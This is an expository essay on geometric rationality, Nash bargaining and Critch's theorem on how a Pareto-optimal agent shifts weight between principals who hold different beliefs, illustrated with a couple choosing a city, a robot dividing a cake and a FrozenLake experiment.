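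Suppose a merged AI could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.90 or the staple target with probability 0.88. If it maximizes the sum of the two utilities, it will always make paperclips, and the staple AI will refuse to merge. Slightly unequal weights would produce an exact tie, but the merged AI would have no reason to prefer a fair coin toss to always making paperclips. A small change in either estimate would also break the tie. A geometric agent with equal powers strictly prefers the toss, which gives the original AIs success probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44. Dai concluded that two AIs that follow standard decision theory may be willing to merge only into an AI that does not follow it.

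The AIs could instead toss a coin that they both trust before merging, and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with the winner's goal. Their chances are again 0.45 and 0.44, so the merged AI does not need to prefer lotteries. But the winner's goal now dominates from the start, and the loser must hand over its resources knowing that it will get nothing. A geometric agent that tosses the coin later faces a similar problem, since it must act on the result after learning it.

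Tossing a coin too early can waste information. Suppose the universe will turn out to be suitable only for paperclips or only for staples, with equal probability, and that whichever goal is feasible is then certain to succeed. Choosing the goal by coin toss before learning which is feasible gives each AI a 25% chance of success, while a merged AI that values both goals and looks before acting gives each a 50% chance. The AIs should therefore use the coin only to choose between complete plans that specify how the merged AI will respond to what it learns.

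The coin need not be fair either. Suppose that without a merger the AIs would go to war, with a 50% chance that the paperclip AI wins, a 20% chance that the staple AI wins, and a 30% chance that both are ruined. If a merger guarantees success for the chosen goal, Nash's rule gives paperclips a 65% chance and staples 35%, so each AI's chance is 15 percentage points higher than its chance of winning the war.

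In Dai's other example, two AIs disagree about a fact. They find a safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would make an attempt, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. An attempt would be worth 1.35, less than the 2 from the other use of the dollar, so the merged AI would try neither combination. The original AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

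### Would one utility function do?

Some critics of geometric rationality think diminishing returns explain a balanced life more simply. If each extra hour of games matters less than the one before, a person with a single utility function will also divide their time between work and play.

For the revised version of Garrabrant's example, the critics' explanation works perfectly. Suppose someone in world i who works for a fraction p of the time gets a utility of

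i × p + log(1 − p).

The logarithm represents diminishing returns to play. This utility is highest when p = (i − 1)/i, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 in the five worlds. The six bargaining parts produced the same proportions, so the plan alone is not evidence that the person has parts.

The explanations make different predictions if work becomes twice as valuable in every world. The bargaining plan stays the same, because every product changes by the same factor, but the person with the single utility function now works 50% of the time in world 1, 75% in world 2 and 90% in world 5.

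Taking the logarithm of the agent's score would not turn the agent into an expected-utility maximizer, although *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests it would. The logarithm applies to each part's expected utility, after the agent has averaged over outcomes. In the coin toss between A and B, the logarithm of each part's expected utility is log ½, while the expected value of the logarithm of its utility is minus infinity. The agent therefore still prefers the lottery.

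People sometimes randomize on purpose, and a strict preference for lotteries would count against any single utility function. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomization in its experiments to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options. Geometric averaging predicts hedging, but the other two causes do not require bargaining parts. Evidence that someone randomizes is therefore weak support for geometric averaging unless it also shows why they do it.

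### Where the powers and zero points come from

In some applications, the powers have an independent source. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take them from a person's credences in moral theories, and in Thompson sampling they are the probabilities that each slot machine is the best. Garrabrant also interprets the powers as the probabilities that someone who has forgotten who they are assigns to being each person. This interpretation makes some sense for a group, but it is hard to apply to one person's wish to play games. In the work-and-play example, the 2/3 is a stipulation.

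An observer who infers the powers from behaviour may only be able to narrow them to a range. Someone who works in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and plays in the other two could have a work part with any power from 2/3 to 3/4. If the person instead works one third of the time in world 3, a power of 5/9 fits exactly, but so does 2/3 if the play part's zero point is one full world of play instead of none. The observer therefore needs to know the zero point to determine the power.

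The choice of zero point can matter even more. Suppose other people have already done 1,000 units of the good that the work part cares about, and the agent counts these units in the work part's utility. Even full-time work in world 5 now raises that utility by only 0.5%, so the best plan is to play in every world. If the agent counts only its own contribution, the original plan is best again.

Garrabrant's *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* makes the related point that when an agent affects only a small part of a large total, maximizing a geometric mean is nearly the same as maximizing a sum, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short range. The post also concedes that geometric rationality is not a complete framework and leaves open where the zero points come from.

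### A preference, or a rule for groups?

Dai explained the failed mergers by arguing that standard decision theory describes individuals, while an AI may have to represent a group. Critics of Garrabrant's theory accept this distinction and use it to argue that geometric averaging is a procedure for settling disputes and should keep its older name, Nash bargaining. They cite Harsanyi's theorem, which allows only weighted sums of utilities.

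Garrabrant accepts that a geometric ranking violates the independence axiom, one of the theorem's assumptions. The ranking is still complete and transitive, because it gives every lottery a number, and in everyday speech that is enough to count as a preference. It is also unclear why having parts should prevent a group from having preferences if it does not prevent a person from having them. The central hypothesis of *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses causal models to define collective agency, but leaves for future work how different kinds of rationality affect a group's tendency to become an agent.

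The critics' case is stronger when two geometric agents bargain with each other. If each is an agent in its own right, the result should be the same as in one large bargain among all their members. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds that this does not generally hold.

Suppose two pairs of people have 4 units to share. No one can get anything alone, but one pair could get 1 unit by working together without the other pair. If all four people bargain as individuals, each gets 1 unit, so each pair gets 2. If each pair bargains as a geometric agent, with the geometric mean of its members' shares as its utility, the pair with the outside option gets 2.5. If each pair's utility is the product of the shares instead, that pair gets about 2.22, although the product and the geometric mean rank every option in the same order.

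An ordinary utility function does not have this problem, because an agent's choices determine everything about it except its zero point and scale, which don't affect Nash's solution. A geometric agent's choices determine only the order of its scores, so someone has to decide how to measure its gains before it can bargain with anyone else.

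## Whether a geometric compromise survives new information

New information can upset the compromise between an agent's parts even after they have agreed on how to measure their gains. This can happen even when they agree on every probability, because how much a given gain adds to the product of their gains depends on what else each part can expect.

### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant imagines Alice and Bob as a married couple deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if there were no other options. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The couple will accept the offer if it comes. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta,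 because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases where they go to California.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Alice and Bob have equal bargaining power, and each has a zero point of 0.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Between the two cities alone, Boston wins by 0.12 to 0.08. The next table compares the two possible plans, using expected utilities.

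| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.2688 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.264 |

Atlanta is therefore the better fallback. But if the job falls through and the couple bargains again, they go back to choosing Boston, although neither has changed their mind about any city. Tossing a coin between the cities would not help, since every mixture scores lower than Atlanta in the advance plan and lower than Boston in the new bargain.

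The reversal occurs because a product responds to proportional changes. With only two cities to choose from, moving to Boston instead of Atlanta doubles Bob's utility and lowers Alice's by a quarter. In the advance plan, the same change raises Bob's expected utility by less than 5% and lowers Alice's by more than 6%.

The weights implied by the Nash solution also change. Each party's weight is its bargaining power divided by its gain, so under the advance plan the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.84 to 0.32, or 21:8. Choosing Atlanta over Boston gives Alice 0.1 more and Bob 0.2 less, which is worthwhile if her weight is more than twice his. Once the job falls through, the Nash solution is Boston and the ratio is only 4:3.

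### Where the independence axiom breaks

Write pC + (1 − p)A for a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. The independence axiom requires that, for all lotteries A, B and C and every p below 1, an agent prefers B to A exactly when it prefers

pC + (1 − p)B to pC + (1 − p)A.

Let A be Atlanta, B Boston and C California, with p = 0.8. The couple prefers B to A, but prefers the lottery containing A to the one containing B.

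According to *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay critical of the axiom, the strongest argument for it is a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond derived independence from two conditions on choices made over time. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. Consequentialism, in decision theory, means that each choice depends only on what can still happen. If the couple bargains again when the job falls through, they satisfy consequentialism but violate dynamic consistency by abandoning their plan. If they move to Atlanta, they keep their plan but violate consequentialism, because their choice depends on a job that Bob can no longer get.

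### Paying to switch

Critics say a trader could exploit such a couple. Suppose Boston is the fallback at first, and the trader charges a penny to change it to Atlanta. The couple agrees, since it prefers that plan. If the job falls through, the trader charges another penny to change back to Boston, and the couple agrees again. It has then paid two pennies to end up with its original fallback. If the job comes through, it has paid one penny for a fallback it never uses.

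Garrabrant replies that the couple would turn down the second trade and move to Atlanta as planned. Bob would accept a worse result because the plan would have served him very well if the offer had come. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, meaning that the agent keeps to the policy that looked best at the start and does not re-evaluate its options after each observation. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, called resolute choice, in 1990.

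The couple can also protect its money through what decision theorists call sophisticated choice. It foresees that it would switch to Boston, so it never pays for the Atlanta fallback. But its plan then scores 0.264 instead of 0.2688, and Alice's expected utility is 0.30 instead of 0.32. The trader's scheme works only on a couple that plans as if it will follow through and then doesn't. The scheme is therefore no reason to reject the geometric ranking itself, but it shows that anyone who uses the ranking needs a policy for responding to new information.

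### What keeping to the plan requires

To keep its plan, the couple needs to remember only a little about how things looked beforehand. If Alice and Bob write down the 21:8 ratio and maximize the weighted sum from then on, Atlanta scores 21 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 10 and Boston scores 9.5, so they move to Atlanta without recalling anything about California. They need to remember the plan itself only when two options tie under the weights.

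They also need some way to commit to the plan, because Bob gains by renegotiating after the job falls through, and the plan will not last if he can force that. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that organizations can supply the commitment. A firm's contracts, for example, can keep employees from walking away whenever a colleague gets the more attractive project.

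People often reopen a fair plan even when they have nothing to gain. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), participants divided lottery tickets between other people. In the paper's illustration, household A already holds ten red tickets, and the participant must divide ten blue ones between A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has a 50% chance of the prize. On learning that the winning ticket is blue, most then want to split the blue tickets equally. If they do, A's chance of winning, calculated before the news, is 75%.

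Such reversals can be deliberate. Roughly 40% of the participants strictly preferred to commit themselves in advance, but those most prone to switching tended to prefer flexibility. Many who had to write a complete plan beforehand included the switch in it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for the simple rule of treating people equally whenever one has to choose. People with this preference would not want the commitment that an updateless compromise depends on.

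Finally, the couple needs a fixed starting point for judging the plan. Suppose that a month earlier, before a successful interview, the chance of the job was only 20%. Judged from that date, the best policy is to move to Boston if the offer doesn't come, however the interview goes. Judged from after the interview, it is to move to Atlanta. An updateless couple therefore must know which date counts before it can decide where to live. Garrabrant extends the reply to couples who never made a plan, saying they should do what they would have chosen if they had thought about it in advance, but these couples have no actual agreement to settle the date.

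### A sequence of choices that is worse for everyone

Reopening the couple's plan helps Bob and hurts Alice. In other cases, choosing afresh makes both parties worse off by their own earlier expectations. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, constructs one as an objection to a moral theory. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The ex ante version takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function f to it and adds up the results:

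f(E[Alice]) + f(E[Bob]).

The function f is increasing and strictly concave, so each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before. If f is the logarithm, the sum f(E[Alice]) + f(E[Bob]) is the logarithm of the product E[Alice] × E[Bob], so the theory ranks lotteries exactly as a geometric agent with equal powers does.

In Gustafsson's case, a fair coin lands and the agent then chooses between "up" and "down". Going up gives Alice and Bob 1 each. Going down gives one of them 1 + δ + ε and the other 1 − δ, where δ and ε are small positive numbers. The coin determines who would gain. For any strictly concave f, there are values of δ and ε for which

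f(1) − f(1 − δ) > f(1 + δ + ε) − f(1),

so the loser's loss counts for more than the winner's larger gain. The theory therefore recommends going up, whichever way the coin has landed, and each person expects 1. Before the toss, however, a plan to go down in both cases would have given each of them an expectation of 1 + ε/2.

The argument carries over to the logarithm. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, going down gives 1.9 and 0.5. The product is 0.95, less than the 1 from going up, so a geometric agent that chooses after the toss goes up. Each person then expects 1, although always going down would have given each of them 1.2. (Halving every figure keeps the utilities between 0 and 1 and changes none of the comparisons.)

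A geometric agent could also randomize after the coin has landed, an option Gustafsson's case leaves out. In the best lottery, the agent goes down with probability 4/9, which gives the favoured person an expected 1.4 and the other about 0.78. Before the toss, each person can therefore expect about 1.09. This is better than always going up but still worse than 1.2, so randomizing only reduces the loss.

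An updateless agent avoids the loss by going down both times. Gustafsson considers this resolute version of the theory and objects that any starting point is arbitrary. If Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, starting from each agent's first choice fails, since each would go up. Starting from the beginning of time raises the question of what someone who might never have existed could have expected then.

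This objection is weaker against principals than against a moral theory, because principals, unlike the parts of a person, signed their agreement on a particular date and can use that date.

### Do past chances count?

Gustafsson also objects that the resolute version gives up the idea behind prioritarianism. Once the coin has landed, going down means knowingly leaving one person with 0.5 so that the other can have 1.9. The loser had an equal chance of winning, but Gustafsson thinks a lost chance should no longer affect the decision. The couple faces the same issue, since moving to Atlanta leaves Bob with 0.2 and is justified partly by a life in California that he will never have.

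Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the opposite view for fair lotteries. Suppose only one of two equally deserving people can have some good, and a coin toss assigns it to the first. If a toss was fairer than simply choosing someone, another toss now seems fairer too. A geometric agent that scored its options afresh would always prefer another toss to either outcome, so it would never hand the good over. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would give the loser an overall chance of three quarters and the winner only one quarter. On their view, having had a fair chance is itself a benefit, which the agent would destroy by ignoring the result.

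Trautmann and Wakker apply similar reasoning to someone who must accept or reject a division of a pie. A random device has assigned the whole pie to a second person and nothing to her. If she rejects this division, neither of them gets anything. She may accept because the device was just as likely to assign her the whole pie. But Trautmann and Wakker expect many people who endorse a procedure beforehand to judge it by its result afterwards.

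A person who takes part in a fair lottery can plausibly care about having had a chance. It is harder to see how a past chance to play games would matter to someone's wish to play them. So for the parts of one agent, the case for honouring old plans depends mostly on the better expected outcomes that such plans make possible.

### Branch-dependent utilities and compensation

Some critics of Garrabrant's example would keep the independence axiom and describe the outcomes in more detail. If "Atlanta after a failed job offer" and "Atlanta with no offer in prospect" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. The couple can then maximize expected utility in the ordinary way, assigning Atlanta a higher utility only in the first case.

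Distinguishing the branches is not enough, because the same failed offer can lead to either city. With the illustrative figures, Atlanta is the better fallback when the chance of an offer is above 50%, and Boston is better when it is below. The couple's utility must therefore also depend on how likely the offer had been. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a description of this kind for the coin toss, in which the outcome includes the chances that each person had. They accept that it may satisfy consequentialism only in a formal sense. Such descriptions also weaken the independence axiom, since a theorist who can add past chances to the outcomes can excuse almost any reversal.

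Another proposal is for Bob to compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. After the job falls through, they could move to Boston and Bob could give Alice 0.15, leaving her with 0.45 and him with 0.25. Atlanta would give them 0.4 and 0.2, so insisting on it would leave both worse off. Such a deal exists as long as each unit Bob gives up is worth more than half a unit to Alice.

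One-for-one transfers would also remove the reason to renegotiate. The couple could agree to split the total equally wherever they lived, getting 0.65 each in California or 0.35 each in Boston. This is a Nash solution both before and after the news about the job. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and then settle up with a payment. The example uses a lifelong choice of home because it is hard to compensate someone for such a large decision.

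### What a fixed weighted sum gives up

A weighted sum with fixed weights never reverses while beliefs are shared. The value of each plan is

0.8 × V(California) + 0.2 × V(fallback),

where V is the weighted sum of the two utilities. The California term is the same in both plans, so the better fallback in advance is also the better city after the job falls through. With equal weights it is Boston both times, by 0.7 to 0.6.

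A choice rule has this stability, called linearity, if, roughly speaking, it gives the parties the same expected utilities whether they choose before or after the uncertainty resolves. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a linear rule that always selects Pareto-optimal outcomes must maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) identifies the linear rules more exactly as weighted sums with "egalitarian tie-breaking", so equality can influence the choice only when outcomes tie on the weighted sum.

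Adding utilities with equal weights is unfair to Alice in the couple's case. Bob gets the job he wants if the offer comes and the city he wants if it doesn't, while Alice gets 0.3 either way, the lowest utility she gives to any of the three places. In Gustafsson's case, going down has the higher sum, 2.4 rather than 2, and gives each person an expected utility of 1.2. But it would still have the higher sum if there had never been a coin and the loser had never had a chance of winning.

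Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this is less of a loss than it seems. If an arbitrator has one indivisible item to give to one of two people, Nash's rule favours a coin toss, whereas a weighted sum never ranks the toss above both ways of giving the item outright. Peitler attributes much of the toss's appeal to its other benefits, since people may like to see a fair procedure, and a coin breaks ties and restrains a biased arbitrator. To exclude these benefits, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. This removes much of the intuition in favour of the toss, but people who care about equal chances for their own sake can still prefer it.

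Peitler recommends the relative utilitarian solution, which adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1. Peitler and Schlag also do this, but the relative utilitarian solution puts 0 at the disagreement point. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) derives the same solution by replacing Nash's contraction independence with a weak form of linearity. Its choice may still reverse if the parties reset the scales after news arrives. In the couple's advance plan, the most Alice could expect is 0.4 and the most Bob could expect is 0.88. On those scales, the Atlanta fallback wins narrowly, by 1.755 to 1.75. After the job falls through, the most either can get is 0.4, and Boston wins by 1.75 to 1.5. To prevent the reversal, the couple has to set the scales once and keep them.

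The same is true of weights that come from a Nash bargain. If Alice and Bob bargain once and then keep the 21:8 ratio, the weighted sum favors Atlanta when the job falls through, so Alice does better than she would with equal weights. But the ratio reflects what each expected at the start and does not change to make up for Bob's bad luck.

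## Why differing beliefs force the weights to move

Fixed weights keep a compromise stable as long as the parties have the same beliefs. When they disagree about what the agent will observe, fixed weights can leave each party expecting less than it could under another policy. A Pareto-optimal policy instead shifts weight towards whoever predicts the observations better. Critch proved this in 2017, and Critch and Russell gave another version of the proof that year. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a small experiment.

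### Betting a cake on its colour

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. It could also give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 27 by his. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake, but both want the robot to act on it because the policy is a bet that each expects to win.

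A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, the weighted sum is 30r if Alice gets all of it, 20 if they share it, and 30(1 − r) if Bob gets all of it. These sums are the same whether the cake is red or green.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | Alice expects 0 |
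| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or shares it | Alice expects at most 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares the cake | Both expect 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or shares it | Bob expects at most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | Bob expects 0 |

The ties need a separate check, because the robot could break them one way for a red cake and the other way for a green one. This does not help. With r = 1/3, the tied options never give Alice more than half the cake, so if q is the probability that Bob gets everything, she expects 20(1 − q). (The printed proof has this reaching 20 when q is 1. It does so when q is 0, and the slip does not affect the argument.)

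If the weights can move, they start out equal, and when the robot sees the cake it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to its colour. A red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1, or 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake. A green cake reverses the weights and Bob gets the whole cake, so the robot carries out the bet. It would do the same for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

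Less confident parties may not want to bet. If each is only 60% sure, the bet is worth 18 to each, less than sharing. A red cake still raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, but the robot gives her the whole cake only if her weight is above 2/3. If her weight started at 0.65, she would get all of a red cake and half of a green one. The weights move whenever the parties assigned different probabilities to what happened, but the agent's behaviour changes only if the weights move far enough.

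### The theorem

The general result covers agents that make many decisions in a row. Each party models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model contains the possible states of the world, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state, and the party's utility function, which may depend on the whole course of events. The models can differ in all these respects, but they must have the same possible actions, possible observations and finite number of steps.

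Write h for everything the agent has observed and done so far, and Pᵢ(h) for the probability that party i's model gave to those observations, assuming the agent took those actions. For every Pareto-optimal policy there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, such that after each h the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

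E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility party 1 expects, by its own beliefs after learning h, if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Each party's weight at any moment is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to what the agent has seen. The theorem extends to any number of parties.

Conversely, a policy that follows this rule with positive starting weights is Pareto-optimal. If one party's starting weight is zero, the rule permits the agent to harm that party even when nobody benefits. In that case, the rule guarantees only that no other policy is better for both parties.

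### Proving it with a hidden coin

As with shared beliefs, the pairs of expected utilities that the agent can reach form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes, for some choice of weights,

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

If the agent mixes two policies, each party's expected utility is still the average of what it expected from each policy separately, even though E₁ and E₂ use different probabilities.

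These weights are fixed, but they apply to a choice between whole policies, made before the agent has observed anything. To find what they imply for later decisions, Critch combines the two parties' problems into one, in which a single decision-maker faces the result of a coin flip that nobody can see. With probability w₁ the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes, and the decision-maker's score is Alice's utility. Otherwise it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes, and the score is Bob's utility. A policy's expected score is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so the best policies for this decision-maker are exactly those that maximize the weighted sum.

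A decision-maker with one set of beliefs and one utility function can build the best policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action after each possible h. To do this, the decision-maker has to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads. By Bayes' rule,

P(heads | h) = w₁P₁(h) ÷ [w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)].

The expected score of action a is P(heads | h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] plus P(tails | h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a]. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which does not depend on a, so dropping it leaves the order of the actions unchanged and gives the expression in the theorem.

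The coin is only a device for the proof, and the agent doesn't have to believe in it. But Critch also considers an agent that does, which would think that either Alice is right about the facts and her values are the correct ones, or Bob is right about both. Philosophers often regard this as confusing what is with what ought to be. Still, a person whose parts each combined beliefs with values could behave this way, moving towards the values of whichever part predicted events best. Critch suggests that this might feel to the person like finding the answer to a moral question.

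### Whose beliefs, and how much weight?

Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the parties share their beliefs. P₁(h) and P₂(h) are then always equal, so they multiply both weights by the same factor and the ratio between the weights stays constant.

When the parties' beliefs differ, the theorem requires the agent to judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and to move the weights. Either requirement can matter without the other. Suppose Alice thinks a floor polish is harmless and Bob thinks it will ruin the floor in thirty years, long after the robot has been scrapped. The robot must use Alice's belief to work out what polishing is worth to her, and Bob's to work out what it is worth to him. But it will never observe anything that bears on their disagreement, so the weights stay the same.

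The robot's daily choice between the kitchen (worth 6 to Alice) and the garden (worth 10 to Bob on a dry day) shows the opposite case. Alice thinks each morning has an 80% chance of being wet, and Bob thinks 40%. Both treat the days as independent, and their starting weights are equal. Each wet morning doubles the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, and each dry one divides it by 3, which is also how the odds between their two forecasts change. If three wet mornings are followed by a dry one, the ratio on the dry morning is 8:3. The robot and both owners can see that it is dry, and they agree on what each job is worth that day. The robot still cleans the kitchen, because 8 × 6 is more than 3 × 10. With equal fixed weights, it would have gone to the garden.

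Desai and colleagues admit that this is a little counterintuitive. People usually trust someone's forecasts more after a run of good ones, but don't usually conclude that the forecaster's wishes matter more. The weights move because each party expected at the start that its own forecasts would do well, so it was glad to accept less in the cases it thought unlikely in return for more in the cases it thought likely.

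### Nash bargaining selects the bet too

Bargaining over the whole policy beforehand does not avoid the weight shift, because Nash's rule always selects a Pareto-optimal policy and the theorem covers all of them. In the cake example, with a disagreement point of 0 for both, the bet has a Nash product of 27 × 27 = 729. Among policies that don't involve chance, the next best give Alice or Bob all of a cake of one colour and share a cake of the other, with a product of 29 × 18 = 522. Always sharing has 20 × 20 = 400. Mixing policies at random does not improve on the bet. The bet also has the highest Nash product if the couple will share the cake whenever they fail to agree, which makes the disagreement point 20 for both.

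Alice and Bob gain equally from the bet, so the Nash solution implies equal starting weights. If the cake turns out to be red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9:1. Bargaining therefore determines the starting weights, and the theorem determines how they change afterwards. The same applies to the couple waiting to hear about a job in California. If Alice had given the offer a 60% chance and Bob 80%, her weight would double relative to his if the offer didn't come, whatever ratio they had agreed on, because she gave that outcome a 40% chance and he gave it 20%.

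If Alice and Bob bargain only after seeing the cake, they share it under Nash's rule. This protects whoever turns out to be wrong, but beforehand each expects 20 instead of 27. Geometric averaging also multiplies expected utilities, so it has the same consequences for the parts of one agent if those parts have their own beliefs.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple computer environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. They gave the grid two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed the agent's policy in advance with an approximate planning method, using 331 sample points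 from the range of beliefs the agent might come to hold.

In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but after eight successful moves it turned and went down to goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The successes therefore multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by about 6. If the weights started equal, principal 1's would then be about 0.86. Where the agent turns also depends on the starting weights and on how far away the goals are.

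In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to 0, principal 2 became dominant, and the agent headed for goal 2. If principal 1 had allowed even a 1% chance of a slip on each move, the slip would have divided the ratio by 20 and left principal 1 some weight that later observations could increase.

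Desai and colleagues also asked when a losing principal might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point on both journeys, they ran 100 simulations of what came next, based on the loser's beliefs about how the world worked, and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned towards goal 1, after which its expected reward fell sharply. Its hope was reasonable given its belief that each further move had a 20% chance of a slip that would transfer all the weight. On the slippery ice, principal 1 lost all hope after the first move.

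One published review of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* asked for stronger tests in settings where the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. Another objected to the words "reinforcement learning" because the agent plans with models it has from the start and does not learn from rewards. The experiment confirms that an agent built on the theorem behaves as the mathematics predicts. It can't show whether real principals would tolerate such an agent, since the simulated ones had no way to leave.

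### What the parties have to know

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the others believe and still does not want to revise its own beliefs. If Alice suspects that Bob is so sure of green because he has looked through the bakery window, she should move towards his view, which makes betting against him much less attractive. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for his information, but leaves open how such a trade would work.

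The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot rationally keep disagreeing if they started with the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current opinions. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch replied that people do not start with the same priors, because they differ genetically and culturally. Different priors would allow the lasting disagreement that Critch's theorem requires.

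Critch's other reply, which makes the theorem harder to apply, is that people rarely have full common knowledge of what they disagree about. When a disagreement seems to persist, more talk usually uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in information. For example, two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might reduce their dispute to a prediction about whether people will end up distressed. If they don't notice that they mean different things by "distressed", a bet on the outcome won't settle what they think it will.

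The parties must also be able to state their beliefs as exact probabilities. One reviewer doubted that people could or would do this, and another pointed to theories in which a person has only a range of probabilities in mind. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups of such people, who rank one policy above another only if it does at least as well under every probability they consider possible. Two people in such a group can favour the same policy for conflicting reasons, even when they have the same range in mind, so vague beliefs do not remove the problem of people agreeing for conflicting reasons.

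People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. Critch told Filan that not allowing for this is a major shortcoming of the theory. If Alice realizes on Tuesday that her reasoning was wrong, the agent will still penalize her for Monday's bad prediction, because her probabilities for every possible sequence of observations were part of the original deal.

### What has to stay in place afterwards

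The agent needs a record of its observations that is sufficient to work out the current weights. In the cake problem, a single ratio is enough. In longer problems, the agent must also track what each party would now believe about the state of the world.

The policy must also bind the parties after they agree to it. But Bob may be able to unplug the robot once it has seen a red cake, and Alice may be able to dye the cake before the robot looks at it. Neither is possible in the theorem, where only the agent acts. Critch and Russell leave it to future work to model principals who keep some control over the agent, and note that real principals usually go on living in the world where their agent operates. The theory also treats the agent's own workings as separate from that world, which is unrealistic for software that others can copy or simulate.

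Even when all the assumptions hold, the starting weights may not determine the policy. If Alice starts with a weight of 9/11, the bet ties with a policy that gives her all of a red cake and splits a green one. The bet is worth 27 to each of them, while the other policy is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. If Bob could get 20 without an agreement, he would accept only the bet, but the theorem does not distinguish between the two policies. Critch proposes altering the utility functions slightly, so that the boundary of the achievable set is curved and each pair of weights selects a single point.

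### Should an agent settle these bets?

Critch does not recommend building agents that follow the rule. In the interview with Filan, Critch called the theorem "simultaneously a negative result" and said the behaviour it describes can turn out badly.

The argument for Pareto-optimality was that it helps people reach an agreement. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 on their own, neither would agree to share the cake, but both would agree to the bet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a researcher, hoped that such attractive terms would encourage rival AI developers to share a system instead of racing to build their own.

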